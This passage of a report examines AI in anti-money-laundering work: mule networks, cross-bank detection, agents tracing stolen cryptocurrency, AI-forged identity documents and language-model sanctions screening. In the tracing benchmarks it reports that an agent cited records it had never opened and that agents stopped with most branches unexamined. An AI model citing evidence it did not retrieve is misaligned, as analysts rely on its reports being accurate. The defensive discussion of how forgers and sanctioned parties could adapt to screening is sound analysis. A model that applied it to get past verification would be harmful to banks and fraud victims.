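That total adds up the amounts in banks' reports and is not an estimate of the money laundered. A report may include attempted payments and lawful ones, and may count the same money when it enters an account and again when it leaves. If $50,000 passes through two mules' accounts at different banks, the banks could report $200,000 between them. Follow-up reports can count the same payments again. But the total leaves out everything the banks failed to notice. The average report covered $2.3 million but the median only about $86,000, so a small number of very large reports make up much of the sum.

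FinCEN's *Treasury Convenes Financial Institutions and Law Enforcement* gives a much smaller figure, $7.1 billion, which covers only the 500 or so reports in which firms had used the advisory's key term by the time of that announcement, so the difference does not mean that laundering fell.

Cash deposits appear in 46,360 of the 137,153 reports, about a third, and account for $33 billion. People who said they were Chinese students are the subject of 20,282 reports. Twelve institutions filed 34 reports on one person between 2015 and 2024, covering more than $81 million. Fifteen of those reports list the person as a student, at four different colleges in California. An institution that saw one college on one form had no reason to doubt it, and the contradiction appeared when FinCEN compared the reports.

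One firm reported a whole network of electronics companies and thousands of cardholders who bought phones and gift cards in bulk. The network made more than seven million card charges worth over $6 billion between 2019 and 2024. The average charge was about $860, which is an ordinary price for a phone.

### Warning signs and nationality

The advisory lists signs that a customer may be a mule. They concern what customers say they do for a living, the documents they show and how money moves through the account:

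- a student, retiree or housewife regularly receives money that the stated occupation cannot explain;
- a passport and a visa carry the same photograph, although the dates of issue are years apart;
- transfers labelled "tuition" or "living expenses" arrive, and the money goes on to unrelated people;
- large cash deposits pay for cashier's cheques, often made out to property companies;
- the customer avoids questions about the source of the money, or calls it the repayment of a loan.

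In its advisory, FinCEN warns that no single sign is decisive and tells banks to consider the customer's history and whether several signs occur together. Yet most of the signs it lists for mules include the words "especially a Chinese national". AP's *The Treasury Department wants US banks to monitor* described the advisory as a call to flag customers who fit a profile.

The statistics cannot justify that emphasis. FinCEN's analysts built their dataset by searching for reports about people with Chinese passports that also contained certain keywords, so nearly everyone in it is Chinese, and it can't show whether Chinese customers are more likely than others to be mules. FinCEN has other evidence, from criminal cases, that these networks recruit among Chinese communities. But even a real difference between groups would be weak evidence about any one customer. If a bank had 10,000 Chinese students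 as customers and 50 of them were mules, 99.5% would be innocent. An honest student whose relatives each send part of the tuition would match several of the signs. And if banks respond to the advisory by examining Chinese customers more closely, they will file more reports about them, which will raise the count in the next analysis.

Screening by nationality is also a poor defence against criminals who adapt, because a network can recruit mules with other passports more easily than it can operate without deposits and onward payments. Every sign in the list still works with nationality removed.

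A compliance agent whose policies include the advisory might give the phrase significant weight. The bank can test this by changing only the nationality, name and passport in a sample of cases and comparing the agent's recommendations.

### How a network replaces closed accounts

Some Chinese-language networks have made recruiting mules a routine service called pao fen, roughly "running points". Account holders, known as runners, register with an online platform, which assigns each of them a transfer to make for a cut. Brokers bring in criminals who have money to move and set the fees, while recruiters look for new runners on social media and among friends. Larger groups called motorcades pass one sum through many accounts in quick succession. A runner need not know any of the others, so an arrest or a closed account barely disrupts the platform, which gives the next job to someone else.

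Finding someone to supply an account does not seem to be hard. The Irish Times' *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (2026) reports that almost half of young adults in Ireland have been approached by people who wanted to use their accounts. Rediff's *Hyderabad Police Busts Mule Account Racket Fueling Cyber Frauds* (2026) describes the arrest of four members of a gang that obtained "bank account kits" and sold them to fraudsters. According to *AI科技追蹤數千Mule帳戶 打擊網路詐騙金流* (葉, 2026), Indian account holders hand over chequebooks, bank cards, SIM cards and online banking passwords. The SIM card lets the buyer receive any codes that the bank sends by text message.

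Some mule accounts come in bulk from careless bank branches. Indian investigators found 850,000 mule accounts in just over 700 branches, or about 1,200 per branch, according to The Tribune's *Over 8 lakh mule accounts unearthed in 700 banks*. The branches had opened many of them without proper identity or risk checks.

Better checks at opening would stop those accounts, but they do less against a real person who later lends or sells an account. *Mule risk moving inwards*, from the British industry body UK Finance, says that new recruits commonly leave their accounts idle until the bank's early checks are over. The Paypers' *Incognia flags rise in cross-border mule account fraud* reports a survey by the security company Incognia in which 64% of financial institutions had suspected or confirmed cases of someone passing an account to an operator in another country. That figure calls for some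 caution, because Incognia sells tools against this and "suspected" is a loose test. Still, an identity check can be correct and fail anyway, because the person the bank verified may later hand the account to someone else.

Networks can also move to another country. ANI's *Fraudsters shift to India-based mule accounts to move stolen money* (2026) reports a finding by BioCatch, another security company, that people who defraud Indian consumers now send more of the money through accounts in India. They relied more on foreign accounts until authorities began raiding scam centres in Southeast Asia.

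The amount that passes through a mule's account before closure is a better measure of a bank's success than the number of accounts it closes. Suppose a network needs 200 working accounts and each lasts 40 days, so it has to find five new ones a day. If banks halve the lifetime of an account, the network needs ten a day, which may be a nuisance but probably won't end the business. The effect on cost can be greater. If an account costs $1,000 to obtain and carries $50,000 before the bank closes it, replacing it costs 2% of the money laundered. If the bank closes it after $10,000, replacing it costs 10%, as much as traditional launderers charge for the whole service.

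Many banks do badly by that measure. In Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Survey* (2026), American institutions often said they first learned of a mule's account after the money had gone.

### What a single file leaves out

No published test appears to measure how well compliance agents detect mules when they review one file at a time, so the following is an inference from how agents and mule networks work.

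Suppose 40 customers of one bank each pass on $10,000 a month for the same network. The monitoring rules flag eight of them over three weeks, and an agent reviews the eight alerts separately. In each file it finds a verified identity, modest sums and the plausible explanation that the customer is helping a friend sell used phones, so clearing any one of the alerts would be reasonable.

A search across all customers would show that 27 of the 40 pay the same small freight company and 11 have logged in from one of two phones. Money tends to leave all the accounts within the same half hour. Six of the eight explanations name the same supplier in nearly the same words. The bank had all of this in its systems, but none of it was in the file that the agent read.

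The rarer a shared payee is, the more it suggests that the customers are connected. Suppose 30 of the bank's 100,000 customers, or 0.03%, would normally pay the freight company. If the eight flagged customers were unrelated, the chance that at least two of them paid it would be about 2.5 in a million. Comparing many payees at once makes coincidences more likely, but even with 5,000 payees this rare, the bank should expect a coincidental match in only about one of every 80 batches of eight alerts, so two matching files are enough to justify a closer look.

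That calculation assumes that honest customers are unconnected, but they often have links to each other. Students who arrive in the same week may share a building and an internet connection and pay the same university. Each kind of link can have an innocent cause, and can also be missing between accounts that are related.

| Link | Common innocent cause | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Families share phones and computers | Mules change devices often |
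| Address | Student halls and shared houses | Recruits live in their own homes |
| Payee | Landlords, utilities and universities | The network uses several payees |
| Timing | Wages and rent fall on fixed days | Runners act when it suits them |
| Explanation | Many people give the same true reason | Someone rewords the text for each customer |

BioCatch's data show that shared devices have become a weak way to link mule accounts. *美國社群銀行數位洗錢案激增25% AI偵測成反制利器* (吳, 2026) reports that more than half of mule activity at BioCatch's mid-sized client institutions started on a new device. But a new device may also mark the moment when the account changed hands. An idle account that suddenly gets a new device, a new login location and a stream of payments is suspicious even if that device appears nowhere else. MuleHunter, a detection tool from the Indian central bank's innovation hub, looks for several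 of these changes, including dormant accounts that become active and unusual login locations.

Payees may be harder to change, because the money has to reach the same few people. Mark (2026), in *Criminals reuse fake bank accounts to scam dozens of businesses*, relays a Reuters report in which a payment security firm found criminals using the same fraudulent accounts against many businesses. When a bank closes a mule's account, the network still has money to move from the same sources to the same destinations, so another customer may soon start dealing with the closed account's payers and payees. The bank can watch for that customer without a confirmed label for the new account, using the replacement itself as a signal.

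A language model could help most by comparing the explanations that different customers give for their transfers. Explanations on the same topic are weak evidence that accounts are linked. FinCEN found that customers who explained transfers from China most often mentioned property or tuition, as honest customers would. Near-identical wording is stronger evidence, but anyone can now have a language model write 40 versions of a story. It would be better to compare details that stay the same when a story is reworded, such as the supplier's name or an invoice number.

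As with bunched deposits, the agent needs another system to supply these links or a tool to search for them. In the mule detector built by Zhang et al. (2026), a conventional classifier uses 280 features to score each customer, some of which describe the customer's position in the payment network. The language model only turns the reasons for each score into text for analysts.

### Detection across banks

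A careful network spreads its accounts across several banks, so no bank can compare all 40. *Project Hertha* measured how much seeing accounts across banks would help. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, ran the project with the Bank of England.

Real data with reliable labels did not exist, so the team generated a year of payments, with 308 million transactions among 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. An AI model trained on anonymised bank records produced the ordinary behaviour. The team then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, designed with expert advice. About 1% of accounts took part in a scheme.

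Each bank could see full data only on its own customers. The payment system's operator could see payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded identifiers of sender and receiver. The team trained the models on the first nine months of data, withholding three of the ten types of scheme, and tested them on the last three months. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest.

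| Share of criminal accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types seen in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Types withheld from training | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Cooperation produced a gain of 5 percentage points overall and 8 for the withheld types. The BIS Innovation Hub reports these gains as 12% and 26%, which are correct as percentages of what the banks found alone. Because the models flagged about as many accounts as there were criminal ones, recall and precision were roughly equal. Even with cooperation, about half of the flagged accounts were innocent.

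The gain was largest for schemes that ran through many accounts at several banks, and the accuracy score doubled for some of these. The payment system's data helped much less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed cash with other kinds of payment. The mules in the networks FinCEN describes deposit cash, buy cashier's cheques and use credit cards, none of which would appear in the payment data that Hertha used.

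In Hertha, models that looked for unusual behaviour without learning from past cases found only 6% of criminal accounts, and 92 to 95% of their flags were false. Models trained on known cases found 39%, and they also did better on types of scheme they had never seen (31% against 5%). A bank therefore can't avoid the delay in getting labels just by searching for anomalies.

The withheld schemes were new to the models, but nobody in the simulation adapted to the models by trying something different after losing an account. The data also contained no business accounts. The results suggest that a wider view helps with unfamiliar patterns, but the benefit could be much larger or smaller against criminals who adapt.

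Real data-sharing schemes have reported counts but not error rates. New Zealand's banks used a shared platform to flag more than 5,000 mule accounts in nine months (Tibshraeny, 2026, *More than 5000 'mule' bank accounts identified in NZ*). In Australia, a joint analysis of data from ten banks exposed coordinated mortgage fraud potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders*.

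Such a scheme also needs to include digital banks and other newer payment firms. *Following the Fraud*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, used Lloyds Bank data to see where known mules sent their money and found that these firms received a disproportionate share. A platform limited to the large old banks would therefore often lose track of the money at the first transfer.

### How well agents trace split funds

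Once a bank or the police know that money is criminal, someone has to trace it through the accounts. Language model agents have been tested on this task on public blockchains, where anyone can see every cryptocurrency transfer.

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 24 real cases from 2018 to 2025, mostly thefts, with 5.05 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain. The agent starts with a few known transfers. It can list an account's payments, inspect a transaction or look for places where money splits, merges or changes into another asset. After at most 50 rounds of searching, it submits the transfers it has identified as part of the case, and the benchmark compares them with labels from earlier research.

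With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the model, the agent's precision averaged 80.82%. Query coverage, the share of relevant transfers that appeared anywhere in the search results, averaged 84.73%. Recall was lower, averaging 59.74%, because the agent did not report every relevant transfer it found.

These averages give a case with 20 relevant transfers the same weight as one with 431,719. Recall was below 2% in the three largest cases, Upbit, PlusToken and Bybit, which contain 98% of all relevant transfers. Across all 24 cases, the agent reported about 12,000 of 692,000 relevant transfers, or 1.7%. Most of the transfers it reported were relevant, but when the money split into tens of thousands of payments, it never saw most of them, partly because it was limited to 50 rounds. Not every omission matters. In one smaller case, 192 of the 193 transfers that the agent saw but left out had an amount of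 zero.

*ABF-Bench* (Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt, 2026) uses more manageable tasks, made by dividing part of the trail from the February 2025 Bybit theft into pieces of 20 to 107 movements each. The agent has a fixed limit on queries and must cite records it has retrieved for each movement it reports. The main comparison covers 31 tasks.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Share of query budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
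| Yu and colleagues' agent (GPT-5.5) | 75% | 92% | 47% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 47% | 92% | 33% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 10% | 87% | 16% |
| Breadth-first program | 88% | 78% | 92% |

The last row is an ordinary program without a language model. It examines every payment out of the known accounts, then every payment out of the accounts those lead to, and continues until it finishes or runs out of queries. It found more than any of the agents, largely because it kept going, while they stopped with more than half of their budgets unused. The agents did worst where one holding split into many branches. Claude Code's score is also low because it often cited records it had not opened, perhaps from memory of a famous theft. Without the retrieval rule, its recall would have been 54%. GPT-6 Astra is newer than these models, but it also left most branches unexplored in the Bybit case in *AMLBench*.

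The agents were better at judging what they found. When money entered an exchange or similar service that the task had not identified, Yu and colleagues' agent recognised this 89% of the time. The program never did, and it went on to trace the service's own payments, which had nothing to do with the thief. A program could list every branch and an agent could judge each one, but neither benchmark tested this design. At a minimum, an agent that traces money should report which branches it did not examine, so that an analyst doesn't mistake a partial list for a complete one.

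The culprits in these past cases split and swapped the money to evade investigators, but they were not adapting to the agent and never saw where a language model stopped tracing. A launderer who learned that agents stop following heavily branched trails would have a reason to add branches, and nobody has measured how far recall would then fall. Banks also start with less information than the agents in these tests. A bank cannot see where money goes after it moves to another bank, and with 40 ordinary-looking customers it may have no known theft to start from.

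## Forged identity documents and AI-made faces at account opening

A mule gives the bank a real identity. Criminals can also open accounts in the name of someone who is unaware of it or does not exist, if they can get a picture of a forged document past the identity check. In November 2024, FinCEN warned American banks that generative AI had made such pictures much easier to produce.

FinCEN (2024) based its alert partly on suspicious activity reports (SARs), in which firms had described a growing number of suspected deepfakes (realistic but false images, videos or recordings made with AI) since 2023. Firms reported that criminals altered pictures of real driving licences and passports or generated new ones, then combined them with stolen or invented personal details. Some of the accounts they opened this way received money from cheque fraud, loan fraud and online scams. Others served as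 funnel accounts, which collect deposits made in many places. The alert shows that the method worked but not how often, because it gives no counts or amounts.

Banks often discovered these forgeries only when they reviewed a customer's opening documents again. FinCEN's reasons for a second look include logins that don't fit the customer's profile, similar accounts that seem to act together, and money that leaves as soon as it arrives. In such cases the document had passed the opening check, and the customer's use of the account made the bank suspicious. A forger who leaves an account idle, or uses it like an ordinary customer, gives the bank no reason to look again, so the reports can't show how many forgeries banks have accepted.

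Investigators in these reviews sometimes matched the identity photo to an online gallery of AI-made faces by running a simple reverse image search. An agent could run the same search on every new application, but it would miss a face that nobody has published.

### Forgeries at $15 each

In February 2026 a Ukrainian man pleaded guilty in New York to charges over a website that sold pictures of fake identity documents. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, buyers could choose driving licences from any of the 50 states or passports from about 56 foreign countries. The picture could look like a scan or a photo of a document on a table, and the site sold packages of up to 1,000. Buyers used it to produce at least 10,000 fakes between 2021 and 2024.

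Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, interviewed the operator after his release. He first edited each document by hand, and a good one could take a week. He then made templates, built a website that filled them in automatically, and only later added generative AI. At about $15 per document, the $1.2 million he agreed to forfeit would have paid for 80,000 documents, so the 10,000 in the charges may be far below the real number.

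His account fits *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026), which examined samples of such services' work. The services appeared to rely on ready-made templates, in one case with only a few backgrounds, and to use AI at most for details such as portraits. Vinogradov also tried publicly available image generators and found that their documents looked plausible but would not pass an expert's inspection. That was one specialist's judgement of selected examples, and a bank's automated check is much less thorough than an expert's. Still, forgeries made from a few templates have parts in common, which a bank that receives many of them can look for.

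The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, which describes "hybrid" identities that merge a victim's details with a suspect's. Criminals have used these identities to open accounts and get past facial recognition. Much of the paper consists of scenarios, and it gives no error rates. AML Intelligence (2026) reports that a later FATF paper, on cryptocurrency and similar assets, found criminal misuse of AI growing at scale.

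### Looking right and being true

FATF's standards require firms to identify customers with "reliable documents, data or information from independent sources". A picture the applicant uploads counts as independent evidence only after the bank has checked it against something the applicant does not control.

Suppose an applicant uploads a passport in the name of Anna Weber. An appearance check looks for the wrong typeface, traces of editing in the portrait, or a surface that doesn't look like a printed page. A source check compares the passport number, name and date of birth with the issuing authority's records, or with a database built from them. A flawless picture of an invented passport passes the appearance check but fails the source check, while a blurred photo of a real passport may do the opposite.

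Better image generators weaken checks of a document's appearance but do not change the issuer's records. Many passports also have a chip that lets a reader verify the data cryptographically. Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) note in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* that chips resist visual forgery but need special readers, which rules them out for many remote applications. Government-issued digital credentials may work for some of these applications. AMLP Forum's *FATF tightens risk based evaluations* reports that FinCEN and the American bank regulators have clarified that banks may use qualifying digital credentials to verify customers.

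The same distinction applies to other paperwork. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) suggests that accountants check a screenshot of a transfer against the ledger, and that people who receive an official notice confirm it with the issuing institution. An agent doing this has to look up the institution's contact details independently, because a forger may have chosen the phone number on the document.

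Source checks can miss forgeries that use stolen details, because those details are true. The defendant in a 2026 case about a scheme that laundered at least $67 million held personal data stolen from thousands of American residents, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Vietnamese National Pleads Guilty To Conspiring To Commit Identity Theft*. If a forger puts such a victim's name, number and date of birth on a licence with a false face, the details will still match the register. Comparing the applicant's selfie with the licence photo does not solve this, because the forger may have supplied both. The bank would need to compare the selfie with the issuer's photo on file, which many banks cannot access.

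### How well language models judge documents

Das and colleagues asked four general-purpose models to judge from photographs whether identity documents were authentic, and to say how confident they were. The researchers made 140 fake identity cards with generative editing, printed them on plastic and photographed each one with four devices, which gave 560 pictures. They added 136 pictures of genuine documents. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if a bank used the models' confidence scores to reject more documents, until only 10% or 1% of the forgeries got through.

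| Model | Forgeries accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Genuine rejected if 10% of forgeries pass | Genuine rejected if 1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% | 6% | 26% | 78% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37% | 0% | 51% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 18% | 42% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 3% | 97% | 100% |

None of these models could safely make the decision alone. If 1% of 10,000 applications were forged, GPT-5 at its ordinary setting would let in 37 of the 100 forgers and turn away nearly 600 honest applicants. If it were made strict enough to stop 99 of the forgers, it would reject more than three quarters of the honest applicants.

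The five specialised detectors in the same test did no better. They accepted 25 to 32% of the forgeries and rejected 32 to 82% of the genuine documents, mostly because they were trained on other kinds of document or forgery. Training on the right documents can help a lot. Das and colleagues describe another study in which a small model, trained on genuine Chilean and Mexican cards, had an error rate of about 1% on Chilean cards and 6% on Mexican ones, while untrained models were wrong more than 45% of the time.

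The figures in the table are less precise than 696 pictures would suggest. Every rate in the first two columns is a multiple of 1/140 or 1/34, so the effective sample was probably 140 forged and 34 genuine cards. If so, GPT-5's 37% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and GPT-5 Mini, which rejected no genuine documents in the test, could have a true rejection rate of up to 10%. Das and colleagues ran the test in June 2026 on models that had successors by the end of the year, and newer models may do better. A bank that accepts uploaded images may do worse, because a forgery that was never printed has no printing flaws to find.

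Results on detecting fake faces conflict. In *Visual Language Models as Zero-Shot Deepfake Detectors* (2025), general models did well on a new set of manipulated portraits, while four of six specialised detectors did poorly. In *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026), nine general models had average error rates of 35 to 50%, close to guessing. The tasks differed, since models in the 2025 paper looked for traces of digital editing, while those in the 2026 paper had to tell a live face from an imitation held up to a camera. A bank should therefore test a model on the exact kind of fake it expects, and test again when new generators appear. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) found that a recent generator left fewer of the flaws that older detectors look for, although the paper's own detector still classified 96% of the test images correctly.

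### Finding contradictions between documents

A forger has to keep names, numbers and dates consistent across a whole application, so a language model has a better chance of helping to catch forgeries here. The evidence comes from human reviewers who checked for consistency poorly. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to put three invented applicants' names on 47 genuine bank statements, pay slips and tax forms. They then paid three experienced loan reviewers to check one applicant's file each, without telling them that anything was forged.

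The reviewers returned 132 judgements, and only 14 (11%) named a problem that the forgery had caused. All 14 concerned numbers that didn't match, such as two versions of an account number. Reviewers also thought some statements looked edited, but the features they pointed to were in the genuine originals.

| Contradictions in the forged document | Judgements | Forgery noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Within the document itself | 23 | 9 (39%) |
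| Only with another document in the file | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None | 31 | 0 |

Three reviewers paid small fixed fees can't represent a profession, and the study included no untouched files, so we can't tell how often they would have raised false alarms. But the pattern is plausible, because comparing every number in 47 documents with every other is tedious for a person and easy for software. An agent that extracted and compared all the identifiers might have found contradictions in as many as 101 of the 132 documents. This is an inference, because Ren and colleagues did not test an agent, and they knew which numbers had changed because they had the originals. Honest applicants also have several accounts and old addresses, so some of the discrepancies an agent found would be harmless.

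Forgers can adapt to this too, by making the numbers agree. Document review caught none of the 31 forgeries that contained no contradiction (last row of the table). To catch such forgeries, the bank has to check with the employer, the tax office or the other bank.

A language model cannot confirm from memory that a passport number exists. Without a lookup tool, it can only judge the document's appearance, however well it explains its judgment. With access to the right registers, it can choose what to verify, handle spelling differences and identify partial matches. The reliability of the result depends mainly on the register. A sensible design therefore requires the register check and does not let the agent skip it because a document looks convincing.

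### What a rejection tells the forger

When a good forgery took a week to make, each rejection wasted a week of work. If a check accepts 1% of forgeries, a forger needs about 100 attempts for each success, which would take nearly two years by hand. At $15 per document, those attempts cost $1,500. If the check accepts 24%, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, the forger needs about four attempts, which cost roughly $60.

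These sums leave out stolen data, phones and labour, and they assume that the forger learns nothing between attempts. In practice, a forger who submits many varied documents can see which are accepted and make the next batch more like them. The acceptance rate then rises with each batch, even though the bank has changed nothing and its test results are the same.

Giving a specific reason for each rejection helps forgers learn faster, just as a precise question about his payments would help Renner. The bank can still ask an honest applicant with a blurred photo for a sharper one, since that request is about picture quality, not authenticity. When it suspects forgery, it can give everyone the same answer and ask for a different kind of proof, preferably one that goes through an independent source.

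Cheap attempts also help the bank in one respect, because every rejected forgery leaves a copy of the forger's work in its files.

### Signals from repeated attempts

Genuine passports from one country share a layout, so a shared template is not evidence of fraud. A match is suspicious when it involves details that should differ between honest customers, such as the table under the document, the shadows and the scratches. FATF describes a bank that noticed odd payments by a company and asked for photos of its premises. The background of the shopfront and interior strongly resembled that of a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer, and the bank concluded that the business was probably fictitious.

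Das and colleagues report a larger example, in which Li and colleagues trained a model to represent each identity document as a list of numbers, with similar documents getting similar lists. They then looked for clusters among 20,448 real-world Canadian documents and found 276 frauds, of which existing detectors had missed 222, or 80%. Nobody had to label these kinds of forgery in advance, so a bank could find a new kind before any account had caused a loss. Das and colleagues do not say how many genuine documents were in the clusters, which a bank would need to know before acting on them.

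False matches add up quickly when a bank compares every application with every other. A bank with 20,000 applications a month has about 200 million possible pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million looks alike by chance, the bank will get about 200 false matches. Comparing only applications from the same day leaves about 6.7 million pairs and 7 false matches, but misses a forger who spreads his attempts over several weeks. One compromise is to accept looser matches among applications from the same day and require closer ones across the whole year. Some real matches are also innocent, such as when a couple photograph their passports on the same kitchen table.

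The bank can then track the number of matches over time. If it usually finds about 7 same-day pairs a month and finds 30 in one week, someone has probably begun submitting variations on a single forgery. Such a burst can appear within hours of the first attempts. FATF lists the use of one device by different parties as a warning sign, and a match between two pictures is much more convincing when both came from the same device.

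When a rejected applicant returns, the bank has to check what changed, because honest people also try again. They usually correct the problem the bank raised and keep the same identity details. A new photo of the same passport is therefore normal, but the same face with a new name, or the same name with a new date of birth, is not. To spot these changes, the bank has to keep rejected applications where its checks can search them. If it discards them or stores them separately from its customer records, the checks will treat each attempt as the first.

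An applicant's behaviour during a live video check can also be evidence of forgery. FinCEN notes that people with forged documents may report repeated technical problems or ask to switch to another channel. Many honest customers have bad connections, so this is weak evidence on its own. It is stronger if, for example, the applicant's document also resembles three that the bank rejected the day before.

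When a second review of an account reveals a forged document, the bank can search all its account-opening documents for the same background and editing traces. The search should include approved customers whose accounts have shown nothing unusual, because a review prompted by suspicious payments would miss them. If their documents came from the same batch of forgeries, the bank can examine their accounts before any stolen money arrives.

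## Name and news screening by language models: two tests

A customer can get past a name check with a genuine document. In February 2023 a British citizen under UK sanctions opened an account at Halifax, a trading division of Bank of Scotland, using a UK passport that spelled the name differently from the sanctions list. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the British Treasury that enforces sanctions, describes the case in *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026). The passport had one letter changed and one added in the forename, one changed in the surname, and no middle name. Such letter changes are common in English versions of Russian names. The bank's software raised no sanctions alert, and 24 payments worth about £77,000 went through before the bank restricted the account. OFSI fined it £160,000.

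OFSI does not say that the customer chose the spelling to evade the check, and the screening software was conventional, not a language model. Such software usually relies on fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings of text are. One common measure, edit distance, counts the letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. "Sergei" and "Sergey" are one letter apart, as are "Marin" and "Martin", but only the first two are the same name. Because both pairs get the same score, a bank that wants to catch most true matches has to accept many false alerts.

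### The Federal Reserve study

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the Federal Reserve Board tested whether language models judge such differences better. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the American sanctions lists and compared each with four strings: an identical one, an altered one with the same meaning, a similar one with a different meaning, and an unrelated one. This made 2,756 pairs.

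GPT-4o wrote the altered and similar versions. The researchers asked it for subtle and plausible changes and checked its output in batches of about 25. For "Havin Bank Limited", the data contain "Havin Bank Ltd" as a true match and "Haven Banking Co." as a false match.

The study covered a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova. The models rated every pair from 0 to 100. Allen and Hatfield compared the ratings with several fuzzy methods, the best of which uses different measures depending on the length of the strings. They first standardised common abbreviations so that fuzzy matching would not give a pair a lower score because one name used "Ltd" and the other "Limited".

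Averaged over realistic thresholds, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true matches. The smaller models found just as many matches, with 80% fewer false positives. The fuzzy method must therefore have missed at least about a tenth of the true matches. Half of all true matches were identical strings, which any method finds, so the fuzzy method must have missed at least about a fifth of the altered ones.

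The models were far slower than the fuzzy methods. The larger ones took three minutes on average to judge 400 pairs, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which fuzzy matching accepts pairs that score above 98, rejects those below 45 and leaves the rest to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. However, they chose the two limits using the same pairs on which they tested the cascade, and a name altered enough to score below 45 would never reach the model.

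### Average accuracy and the worst case

Nobody in the study was trying to evade screening. Most of the altered names look like a clerk's shortcuts, such as "Ins. Co." for "Insurance Company". Someone who wanted to evade screening would keep using whichever version got through.

Suppose a sanctioned company could plausibly write its name in 100 ways, and a bank's screening recognises 99 of them. If the company picks a spelling without thinking about the bank, the chance of detection is 99%. If it tries one spelling after another until one passes, and then uses only that spelling, the bank's detection rate for this company falls to zero. The search would take about 50 attempts on average, and each would leave a record at the bank. The screening's average accuracy across spellings is 99% in both cases, but it measures the bank's risk only when the company doesn't search for a spelling that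 passes.

Allen and Hatfield also left out the names of individuals, because the lists contain many phonetic transliterations of them. They used only ten countries, whose main languages are all written in the Latin alphabet. They report that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common languages of origin on the American lists. We therefore can't tell from the study whether a language model would have caught the Halifax customer.

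*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested such spellings. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, created 1,200 fictional customers based on people on the UK and EU sanctions lists and altered their names by fixed rules. The first version of the screen used fuzzy matching to search for them. The second added embeddings, lists of numbers that let software match similar names even in different scripts.

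| Customer's name compared with the list | Share found, fuzzy matching | Share found, with embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name, alias or changed word order | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |
| All 1,200 customers | 93% | 95% |

Although the average was 93%, nearly a third of the listed people in one group raised no alert on their own entry. A compliance agent that reviews alerts would not have seen those missed matches.

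Three open language models then reviewed the alerts that the screen raised. Huyut's written policy let them dismiss an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was not the listed person. The models missed between 1.6% and 2.2% of the listed people, after Huyut excluded a few customers with wrongly generated birth dates. A simple rule that compared birth dates missed none, but it sent 298 innocent customers to an investigator, while the models sent between 7 and 206.

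Each model made a different kind of mistake. One treated small date discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, as proof of a different person, although the policy said otherwise. Another treated names with reordered words or typing errors as different names. The third usually described the name and date correctly as compatible but dismissed the alert anyway. Software could catch this last error by comparing the model's stated assessment with its decision. Huyut recommends using code instead of a model to compare dates, and having people review a sample of the dismissed alerts.

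These regular patterns matter more against an adversary than the 2% suggests. Huyut ran the models at a setting that makes their answers as repeatable as possible, so a name and date combination that passed once would probably pass again. This is an inference, because the variants came from rules and nobody adapted them to the models' replies.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, also leaves deliberate evasion out of its scope. It contains 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar sources. On a sample of them, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 99%, against 91% for a rule-based matcher. The gain came from fewer false alarms, since the matcher found slightly more of the true matches (99.4% against 99.1%). The models' errors were concentrated in names written in different scripts and, as in Huyut's test, in small date discrepancies. Only 3.8%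 of the pairs had one name in the Latin alphabet and the other in another script, so a model could get all of these wrong and still classify about 96% of all pairs correctly.

The gap can be much wider in small models. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked a model with 7 billion parameters whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. When the questions were in Marathi, it recognised 35% of true pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. It was right about nearly all the pairs of different people. Because most alerts are false, a bank that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice the problem. Much of it came from a badly placed cut-off for declaring a match, which Gopal and colleagues could largely correct.

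With fuzzy matching, a bank can lower the threshold or inspect names that score just below it. Allen and Hatfield found that the language models' scores clustered near 0 and 100, and that changing the threshold made little difference. A disguised name that fools such a model may therefore score near 0, along with thousands of unrelated names, rather than just below the threshold. The bank has to look for these misses by testing the model on difficult spellings. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), which draws lessons from the Halifax case, advises firms to ask whether their screening can handle variants in spelling and transliteration.

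### A punctuation mark in a name field

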